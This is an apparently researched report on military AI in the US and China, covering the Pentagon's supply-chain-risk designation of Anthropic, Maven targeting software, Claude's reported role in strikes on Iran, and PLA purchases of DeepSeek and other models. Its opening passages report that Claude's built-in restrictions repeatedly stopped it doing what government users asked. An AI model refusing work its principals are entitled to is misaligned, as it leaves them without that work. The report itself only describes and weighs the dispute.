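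On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing operation.

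The judges disagreed most sharply about motive. Lin thought the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's public statements, and she could cite Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's "hostile manner through the press" among the risks. Katsas thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The timing gives him some support. The Pentagon demanded that term in the fall, months before the dispute became public, and Hegseth's January memo applied it to every supplier of AI services.

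They also differed about Claude's refusals. In the case before Lin, the government repeatedly cited an incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records risk scores but cannot interfere with the model. If the refusals all came from the commercial version, they are weak evidence that Claude would fail a soldier. Katsas's broader point, that an AI model can behave in ways its user does not expect, applies equally to ChatGPT and Grok.

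Because the two cases rested on different laws, the September ruling did not overturn Lin's. Together, the rulings seem to let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but not punish companies for using Claude elsewhere. They also seem to bar several civilian agencies from enforcing Trump's ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

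### What the dispute removed and what it hastened

The dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil altogether. Claude was already approved for the required level of data, so it could plausibly have launched there months before ChatGPT did. Instead, Gemini was the only chatbot available to office staff on the site for almost nine months.

The Pentagon had to remove Claude from classified systems, where people were using it, including in live operations. The 180-day deadline passed on 1 September, but Lin's injunction had complicated the schedule, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. He said troops liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors had told Reuters in the spring that they considered Claude superior and were reluctant to give it up.

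Nobody has published a test that would settle this. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he was not neutral, while staff who knew Claude well may have disliked any change. If the military stopped receiving new versions from Anthropic in March, the troops may also have been comparing new ChatGPT models with an old version of Claude.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, known for its cyber capabilities, while the government's ban on the company's technology was in place. Officials who believed that Anthropic might sabotage its software would hardly have wanted it at the NSA, so the exception fits a dispute over contract terms better than a fear of sabotage.

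The break probably brought in other suppliers sooner. The Pentagon had wanted several from the start and made four awards in 2025, but by the end of that year only Claude was part of its classified work. The eight agreements came nine weeks after the break, and troops were using two replacement models by September. Much of that effort, however, went into restoring a capability the Pentagon had already had. Engineers spent the spring and summer moving Maven to new models when they could have been adding those models alongside Claude or extending AI to units that had none.

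The dispute also changed what the Pentagon looks for in a supplier. The suppliers chosen in May had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their products, and Michael singled out open-source models as a new effort for the department. If the Pentagon can run and modify a model itself, the developer has little power to withdraw it later.

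## AI in US military operations and weapons programmes

The US military was using AI to find targets in war zones by December 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. Its main targeting software, Maven Smart System, now has more than 100,000 users, and officials say it played a large part in the 2026 air campaign against Iran. The Pentagon has been much slower to field autonomous drones, even though it explicitly cited China to justify that effort.

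### How Maven Smart System works

Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map and helps staff choose and attack targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps in this process.

When a drone films a vehicle, a computer-vision model (software that recognizes objects in images) puts a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen, and the analyst checks the label. A user can then mark the vehicle as a target and compare nearby aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next.

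Language models came later, and in November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Staff can ask such a model about documents they upload or have it look for patterns among thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and ran part of Maven, said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The estimate came without published measurements.

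In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the difference comes from two decades of better sensors and networks, and an exercise is easier than a war. But even if Maven cut the staff needed only tenfold, 200 people could do the work of 2,000. Those who think AI adoption depends on how fast organizations adapt expect such a large change in how a headquarters works to take decades.

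### From drone video to 100,000 users

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017, three months before China published its national AI plan. The founding order mentioned increasingly capable adversaries and competitors, but the project's first task was to sort drone video from the war against Islamic State. Drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

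*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and dates the Maven software's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Maven was already in operational use during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, when it detected a vehicle that American analysts had missed and the ground commander, relying on that detection, called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

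Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. But the first Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia that same year, which could explain the rise on its own. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified by the Pentagon.

Palantir signed a five-year contract in May 2024 to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract's ceiling was $480 million, which the Pentagon raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System* describes a separate contract, worth up to $99.8 million over five years, that opened the software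 to all the military services. Like the AI developers' awards, these figures are maximums rather than amounts paid. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Two officials have given most of the Maven user counts. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gave the first, reported in Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*. James Mazol, the research official who also supplied figures for GenAI.mil, gave the later ones, reported in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

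| Date | Users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | About 5,000 | Implied by Whitworth's statement that use had quadrupled in a year |
| Spring 2025 | About 20,000 | Whitworth (Defense Daily) |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol (Harper) |
| 22 September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol (Harper) |

Mazol linked the latest growth to the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. But proportional growth was fastest in the year to spring 2025, mostly under President Biden. The total then rose two and a half times in about eight months, and doubled in the next eight. The war and Hegseth's January memo may have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed, but neither produced an obvious jump. Stanley told Congress in May that the number of users had quadrupled during the war. Mazol's figures don't support that, unless Stanley was counting a single command or people active at one time.

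Many of these users do not work on targeting. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley said the Pentagon was extending Maven to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets, and that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System*, a running list of its coverage, includes a Marine Corps order requiring units to file their situation reports through a new app in Maven.

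The Marine Corps has gone furthest in giving out Maven Smart System accounts. It bought unlimited access on the secret network in August 2025, according to its *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS*. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026, everyone assigned to the listed commands has been able to get an account on any network they are cleared for. Not everyone with access necessarily uses the system, and training has lagged behind access. In the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, the official planning an eight-hour course for operators said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible.

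### The air campaign against Iran

The Iran war provides better evidence that military decisions depend on Maven. CSIS writes that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Stanley said it helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. If these accounts are right, US forces used Maven in operations on a very large scale.

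The extent of Maven's help is unclear because officials have not said how many targets it found first, how many were on lists that analysts had drawn up years earlier, or how many of its suggestions people rejected. Planners had also worked on a possible attack before the war, so the first day's total partly reflects their preparation. Over the next 37 days, the average was about 325 targets a day, a third of the first day's total.

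Whitworth has said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate it could have produced 13,000 in 13 hours, so aircraft, munitions and the time people needed to review each target are likelier to have limited the campaign than the number of recommendations. Stanley said the war had exposed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock.

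### Language models in live operations

The military clearly had Claude in Maven when the war began, since Emil Michael has spoken on the record about replacing it there. But the accounts of what Claude did there come from anonymous sources.

In Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), one person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's technology was supporting military operations, including in Iran. Reuters added that Claude was "likely" helping to analyze intelligence and plan operations.

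The Washington Post had more sources and made a stronger claim. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026) reprinted part of the Post's report, in which three people familiar with Maven said it was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets in Iran. Two of them said Claude and Maven together were in daily use across most of the military. In another passage, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), two people said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, given their precise coordinates and ranked them by priority.

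US Central Command, which ran the Iran war, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

None of this wording makes clear whether Claude itself proposed targets. Maven's computer-vision models also detect targets, and Claude may have sorted or summarized what other software had found. An analyst can check a summary of 200 reports against the originals, but may have no clear evidence to check when a language model suggests a target.

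The US military had reportedly used Claude before, in the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) states as fact that Claude was used in the raid, and CSIS adds that it ran in an unidentified Palantir system. Claude's task in the raid does not seem to be public.

ChatGPT and Grok have since replaced Claude in Maven, but that doesn't show that anyone used them to plan strikes on Iran. If the 38 days of bombing were consecutive, they ended in early April, and the new models may have come into use after most of the strikes.

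The US military was using Claude in a major war less than 16 months after Palantir's announcement. That is fast for the Pentagon, but most of the period came before Hegseth's memo, and the first large test was in the Middle East rather than the Pacific.

### What Congress has not been told

In March, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he didn't have enough detail to know whether a person approved every strike. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes him as saying, "My plate is full already." Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings and much more information. Rob Wittman, a Republican member, was confident that a human always decided whether to use a weapon. Senator Mark Kelly pointed out that Congress had set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations.

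In a letter to Hegseth four months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was still asking whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of target selection and how it checked the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information. She also asked for the full terms of the May agreements with eight AI companies and for the tests used to compare their models, and gave him until 20 July to reply. Stanley's remarks in September partly answer her first question, since he openly credited Maven with helping to strike targets. Her question about accuracy seems to have no public answer.

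A strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war raised urgent questions about accuracy. The strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a letter from senators published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). In March, House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked the target, Common Dreams reported.

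In July the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing, according to a Reuters story carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and Reuters' sources said the officials who prepared the target files appeared to have used outdated intelligence. No published evidence shows that AI contributed to the mistake. Old data can cause such an error without AI, although staff who move faster from a file to a strike have less time to notice that the file is wrong.

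### Replicator and its successor

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator program in August 2023 to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. She promised thousands of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in battle, within 18 to 24 months. Replicator is an unusually good test of the view that rivalry speeds adoption, because the Pentagon named China as the reason and set a target number and a deadline.

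By that deadline, in August 2025, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands, according to press reports at the time. It did not publish a full count. The reports said that some drones were unreliable, too expensive or slow to manufacture, and that the Pentagon had trouble finding software that could control many different types together.

Supporters of the rivalry view can fairly reply that hundreds of new weapons in two years is quick for a department that often takes a decade to field one. Fear of China may have sped up the purchases, even if it didn't make Hicks's promise realistic. To show that it did speed them up, supporters would need to compare these purchases with those of similar drones that the Pentagon bought for other reasons.

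Maven spread faster than Replicator, although Replicator had the clearer connection to China. Horowitz's theory predicts this order, since analysts could add Maven to their existing work, while Replicator depended on factories and on units willing to fight in a new way.

In 2025 the Pentagon passed Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. The administration has requested $55 billion for the group's autonomous warfare work in a single year, compared with about $1 billion planned for Replicator over two years. The money could fix a production shortage, but it would not by itself supply the missing control software or train the units.

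### The deadlines of 2026

Hegseth's January memo called for first demonstrations of the seven pace-setting projects by July 2026. Five of the projects concern combat or intelligence, and as of early December there seems to be no public account of whether their demonstrations took place or how they went. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (August 2026), a Pentagon official listed the projects among the ways CDAO supports the combatant commands, but gave no results.

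The two office projects are easier to follow because GenAI.mil is in wide use and its agent-building tools serve nearly the same purpose as Enterprise Agents. This fits the prediction that office tools come first. However, the Pentagon has good reasons to keep a drone-swarm test secret but would have no reason to hide a popular chatbot, so the lack of public information about the other five projects is only weak evidence that they are delayed.

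*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) gives better reasons to expect delay. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, writes that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software and have no common standard for what counts as enough evidence. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts when aircraft engines need repair, the Navy would retest it from scratch before using it on ships' turbines. Courtney points out that the Barrier Removal Board's case-by-case waivers don't create a standing route to approval.

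Stanley gave a similar account in September. He said the Pentagon had cut the time needed to select a vendor "from months to single-digit days", but the whole path from a call for proposals to an authority to operate "could be 18 months". A project that began with the January memo could therefore have met its July demonstration deadline and still not reach routine use until mid-2027.

Maven also had a deadline, set in March when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a program of record (a formal program with its own place in the budget) by the end of September. Sources told DefenseScoop in August that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about progress beyond "fragmented deployments". An official did not say whether every combatant command could use Maven's latest features. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced whether it met the deadline.

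### AI and autonomy budgets, 2024 to 2027

Budget figures for military AI have risen sharply, but much of the increase comes from changes in what the Pentagon counts. All the sums below are requests to Congress.

| Fiscal year | Requested | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomy, including drones and uncrewed vessels |
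| 2027 | About $55 billion | The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| 2027 | Nearly $30 billion | AI Arsenal, for supercomputers and related infrastructure |
| 2027 | $2.3 billion | Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system |

The 2026 figure is more than seven times that of 2025, but the 2026 budget was the first to give autonomy its own category. About $9.4 billion of the figure was for aerial drones, which the Pentagon had been buying for decades. Without them, the figure would be about $4 billion, which still includes more kinds of spending than the earlier AI totals did.

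The 2027 rows, by contrast, cover only three large items and leave out AI spending elsewhere in the department. They may also overlap with other published sums. For example, DefenseScoop reports a request of more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, and that request could be part of the $2.3 billion.

Appropriated sums are harder to find, because Congress mostly funds particular programs rather than "AI" as a whole. The Pentagon secured about $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2024, partly by moving money from other programs, and requested a similar amount for 2025. AI Arsenal was still before Congress in late September 2026, according to Harper. There seems to be no published total for what the Pentagon actually spent on AI and autonomy in any of these years.

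## What procurement records show about the Chinese military's use of AI

The PLA does not publish user counts for its AI tools, whereas Pentagon officials give new figures for GenAI.mil at conferences. Most of what outsiders know comes from research papers, patents and PLA procurement notices. These records show that the PLA tried to buy AI thousands of times in 2023 and 2024, and that it has asked for particular commercial language models since at least October 2024. They contain very little about what happened after a company won a contract.

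### From a research paper to a working system

Suppose a team at a Chinese military university publishes a paper about a language model that summarizes foreign news for intelligence officers, and then applies for a patent. A year later, a PLA unit publishes a tender for a similar tool, and a company wins the contract. The company installs the software, the unit accepts it, and analysts start using it for their daily reports. A project can fail at any of these steps, and outsiders usually see less of it as it advances.

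| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper or patent | A named team worked on the idea and may have built a prototype | Whether any unit wanted it |
| Tender | A unit wanted the product | Whether any company could supply it |
| Award notice | A company won the contract, often at a stated price | Whether the company delivered, and whether the product worked |
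| Delivery record | The unit received the product | Whether anyone uses it |
| Evidence of fielding | Trained staff use it in exercises or missions | How well it would work in a war |

Public procurement records mostly stop at the award, so they usually don't show whether or when a system was deployed. For example, an analyst in Beijing who had read only the Pentagon's 2025 award announcements would not have known that ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than a year later and Claude never did.

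Procurement records can also understate the PLA's use of AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own equipment. A PLA unit that already owned a suitable server could install one without publishing a tender.

### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as a move from mechanization (modern machinery) to informatization (networks and data) and then to intelligentization (AI and other emerging technologies). The PLA hopes intelligentized warfare will let it process information faster than its enemy and strike the points on which the enemy's forces depend, such as sensors and command posts. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe this doctrine in *China's Military AI Wish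 List* and then examine what the PLA had tried to buy.

Researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests using keyword searches and a language model, machine-translated them, and read a large subset themselves. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted software that would predict the "future direction" of certain kinds of events. Many units wanted better ways to detect US ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. The PLA also sought facial recognition and tools for making and detecting deepfakes.

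Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. They took this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. That is plausible, but the PLA presumably buys its most important systems in secret, so public requests would probably look the same even if it were further along. The deadlines also show only when buyers hoped to receive the goods. Comparing them with the 18 months that Cameron Stanley gave for the Pentagon's whole path to approval would require actual delivery dates.

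Other researchers cannot easily check the findings. The requests are no longer online, and the CSET team left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. The team also did not count requests by purpose, since many were vague or covered several tasks. The study therefore cannot show whether the PLA wanted targeting tools more than, say, translation tools.

An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), analyzed 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. It found that 3,789 organizations had bid and 1,560 had won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices with a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which might pay for a small software project or a few servers. By comparison, the ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract is nearly $1.3 billion.

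There were about three requests for every award, but this ratio does not show how many requests failed. CSET did not match requests to awards, the PLA may not publish every award, and it can advertise the same project more than once.

The PLA's AI-related contract awards increased moderately between 2023 and 2024. It published 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth. Their total value grew by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. McFaul and colleagues call this a significant expansion, but two eight-month periods are too short to establish a trend, and the researchers lacked some of the contracts from early 2023. Their broad definition of AI-related purchases also included virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing.

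State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties made up eleven of the top fifteen contract winners. But of the 338 organizations with at least two awards, nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies, two thirds of them founded after 2010, won 764 contracts. Some almost certainly have informal or hidden links to the state. Even so, the PLA is clearly buying from many companies beyond its traditional suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it turned to the frontier AI developers.

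### Tenders that name DeepSeek and other models

Both CSET studies cover the period before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. In their April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick announced a further study of the PLA's purchases of large language models. That study does not seem to have been published yet, as it was not among the September 2026 titles at the top of CSET's *Reports* page. But the article previewed some of the tenders, and other researchers have published their own searches.

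*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, identified dozens of procurement documents in six months that explicitly required tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or several million in half a year. But counting notices is a poor way to estimate the number of users, because one contract might supply a single laboratory or every headquarters in a region.

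Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker. The company has also won defense contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (10 million renminbi is about $1.4 million) for AI hardware, built mostly around Huawei's chips.

Reuters also reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, or establish whether suppliers had built all the products. For example, it could not learn whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives.

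The newest examples come from a joint investigation by two US House committees, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency IANS, describes the investigation's purchasing records. The table combines some of those records with the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick described.

| Notice | What the PLA buyer wanted | Models named | Reported by |
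|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, which staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range, where staff practice on computer systems | DeepSeek and "other large models" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a research laboratory | DeepSeek, Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
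| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software and agent development on an internal network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

In March 2025 a PLA unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a training system that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Because the range is for training, even a finished one would not show that the PLA had used DeepSeek against a real network. The House committees cited a notice dated 10 July, apparently in 2026, that used the same two phrases. If both notices belong to one project, the PLA was still buying parts of it 16 months later, and a count of notices would include the project twice.

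The laboratory that wanted 16 export-controlled H100 chips planned to use them with DeepSeek and Qwen models to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. That many chips would be enough for a research team but not for a chatbot serving a large part of the armed forces.

The May 2026 project comes closest to GenAI.mil. The buyer wanted four families of models to run entirely on a military network with no internet connection, where staff could use them to write software and build agents. But the document was a request for comments, which normally comes before a tender, so the PLA had only described what it might buy.

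In 2025 most of the known procurement notices named DeepSeek, and by 2026 buyers were often asking for several models. The PLA may want to avoid depending on one developer, as Emil Michael said the Pentagon should have done. It may also have more good Chinese models to choose from. Researchers picked these notices because they were interesting, so the sample is not representative.

### Signs of delivery and use

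*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, comes closest to documenting a delivery of AI to the PLA. Haver compared articles by PLA staff with patents, procurement records and contractors' publicity, and judged that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work and had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. A Chinese defense contractor said it had already supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analyzing open sources such as news and social media.

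If that is true, part of the PLA had a customized DeepSeek model less than five months after the release that made the company famous. That would be quick by Pentagon standards, although the contractor may have supplied only one small unit. Haver warned that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate, and thought it was unclear how much the PLA would use generative AI in its intelligence work.

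The most detailed design that Haver found is in a patent application from a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned weapons company. The institute's researchers proposed to adapt an open-weight model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University using news, agents' reports, intercepted signals, satellite images and technical data about weapons. For each task, the software would then give the model a role and instructions, such as to act as a strategic analyst and look for hidden threats. China's patent office granted the patent in May 2025, but the grant does not show that any analyst has used the system.

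Norinco unveiled a military vehicle, the P60, in February 2025. Reuters reported that it ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support work autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. The unveiling came only weeks after DeepSeek's breakthrough, so Norinco had probably added the model to an existing vehicle. It also does not show that the PLA has bought the P60. Beijing's military parade in September 2025 included autonomous aircraft and underwater drones, according to The Decoder's account of an article by the CSET researchers. The parade shows that these machines exist, but not how well their software works.

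A senior engineer who helped develop China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team, which works for an aircraft company rather than the PLA, was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research, according to Cheung and Lau. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that some Chinese military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the output of models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

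Performance claims need particular care. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a conventional team of planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The planners would have to finish a scenario about every 17 seconds for two days without a break, so the comparison is not very credible, even if the software is fast.

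### Doubts and obstacles inside the PLA

PLA researchers have written frankly about the weaknesses of language models. In February 2024, Haver reports, researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools could have catastrophic consequences if they were built into command systems. A few months later, other researchers from the academy and two civilian universities wrote that existing models made up too much to be used directly for open-source intelligence. Models have improved a great deal since, so these objections are probably weaker now.

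The shortage of suitable data may last longer. Buying a better chatbot would not solve two problems that the academy's researchers described. An intelligence model needs examples of intelligence work, but much of this material is secret and therefore difficult to use for training. The researchers also feared that foreign agencies would plant convincing fake documents for Chinese analysts to find.

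In 2025 other military authors assessed DeepSeek in particular. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy who thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones. The experts considered V3 more compact, but said it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The size comparison is odd because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full versions are the same size. Either the experts meant a smaller version or they had not worked closely with both models. Research institutes also reported that response times were uneven and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

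The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has repeatedly promised that human commanders will keep the final decision. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles by keyword and found 45 that made this point in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the promise became more common even relative to coverage of AI. Lim notes that articles in an official newspaper can't show what individual officers believe.

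China's leaders appear to distrust their officers. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Lim sees both the purges and the interest in AI as attempts by Xi Jinping to control an army whose competence he doubts. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. This gives Beijing a domestic reason to adopt AI quickly, although the weaknesses would matter most in a war with a strong opponent such as the United States.

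Corruption could make AI less reliable and harder to judge. *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study of the PLA (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), lists defective equipment, falsified training certificates and fabricated maintenance records among corruption's possible effects. A model trained on false maintenance records will predict breakdowns badly, and a commander who receives a false test report may think a failed system works. Jones and colleagues also expect the PLA to have trouble finding and striking targets it has not planned for. Maven helps US forces with this task, so this assessment fits poorly with the idea that the PLA already relies on a comparable system. But Jones and colleagues set out to study the PLA's weaknesses, partly because they thought other analysts had concentrated on its strengths.

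Access to chips is another constraint, though it is hard to tell how serious. A senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology told Reuters that US restrictions had affected the university's AI research "to some degree". Reuters found 35 patent applications from that university and others with close military ties that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's alternative. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA issued hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Military buyers therefore still want American chips, but the requests don't show how many they obtained or how much work they had to give up without them.

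Secrecy hides both failures and successes. A PLA unit that abandoned its chatbot after a month would have little reason to announce it, and a unit that used AI every day to track American submarines would have even less reason to disclose that.

### Sources that favor particular US policies

Several of these sources support restrictions on trade with China. McFaul and Bresnick used procurement tenders to argue that Washington should limit China's access to advanced chips. They concede that public documents do not support comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI. They also write that the PLA "is deploying those models", but their examples are requests to buy.

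The Republican chairmen of the House investigation want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. One of them, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary in January about Nvidia's technical support for DeepSeek. In the letter, described in Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), he asked the government to make sure that exported chips do not help China's military. In their November report, the committees said with "moderate confidence" that visits to Zhipu's offices by people linked to a PLA cyber-intelligence unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit. They did not report what the visitors discussed, and they identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

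Nvidia has an opposing commercial interest. A spokesman told Reuters that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", which would make export controls look pointless. These interests don't make the tenders less authentic, but they are a reason to check whether a writer who refers to "adoption" has evidence of more than a request for bids.

The Pentagon's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025), published in December 2025, states that Chinese companies and universities "narrowed the performance gap" with leading American language models during 2024 (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). It also states that China "continues to accelerate its development of military technology", including AI (quoted in Deseret News, 2026). According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025),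 the report says smugglers had probably helped DeepSeek and Huawei obtain American chips for projects of possible military importance.

These statements are about research, products and supplies, and do not show how many Chinese troops use AI. The Pentagon also has a financial interest in the subject, because its officials cite China when they ask Congress for money.

### The stage the PLA has reached

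Some PLA staff almost certainly have access to language models, based on the contractor's statement, the award notices, and military researchers' accounts of building systems on Meta's Llama and other models. Those researchers have clearly used the models, at least in the laboratory. Cheung and Lau say that some pilots are under way. The number of people with access is unknown and could be a few thousand or several hundred thousand.

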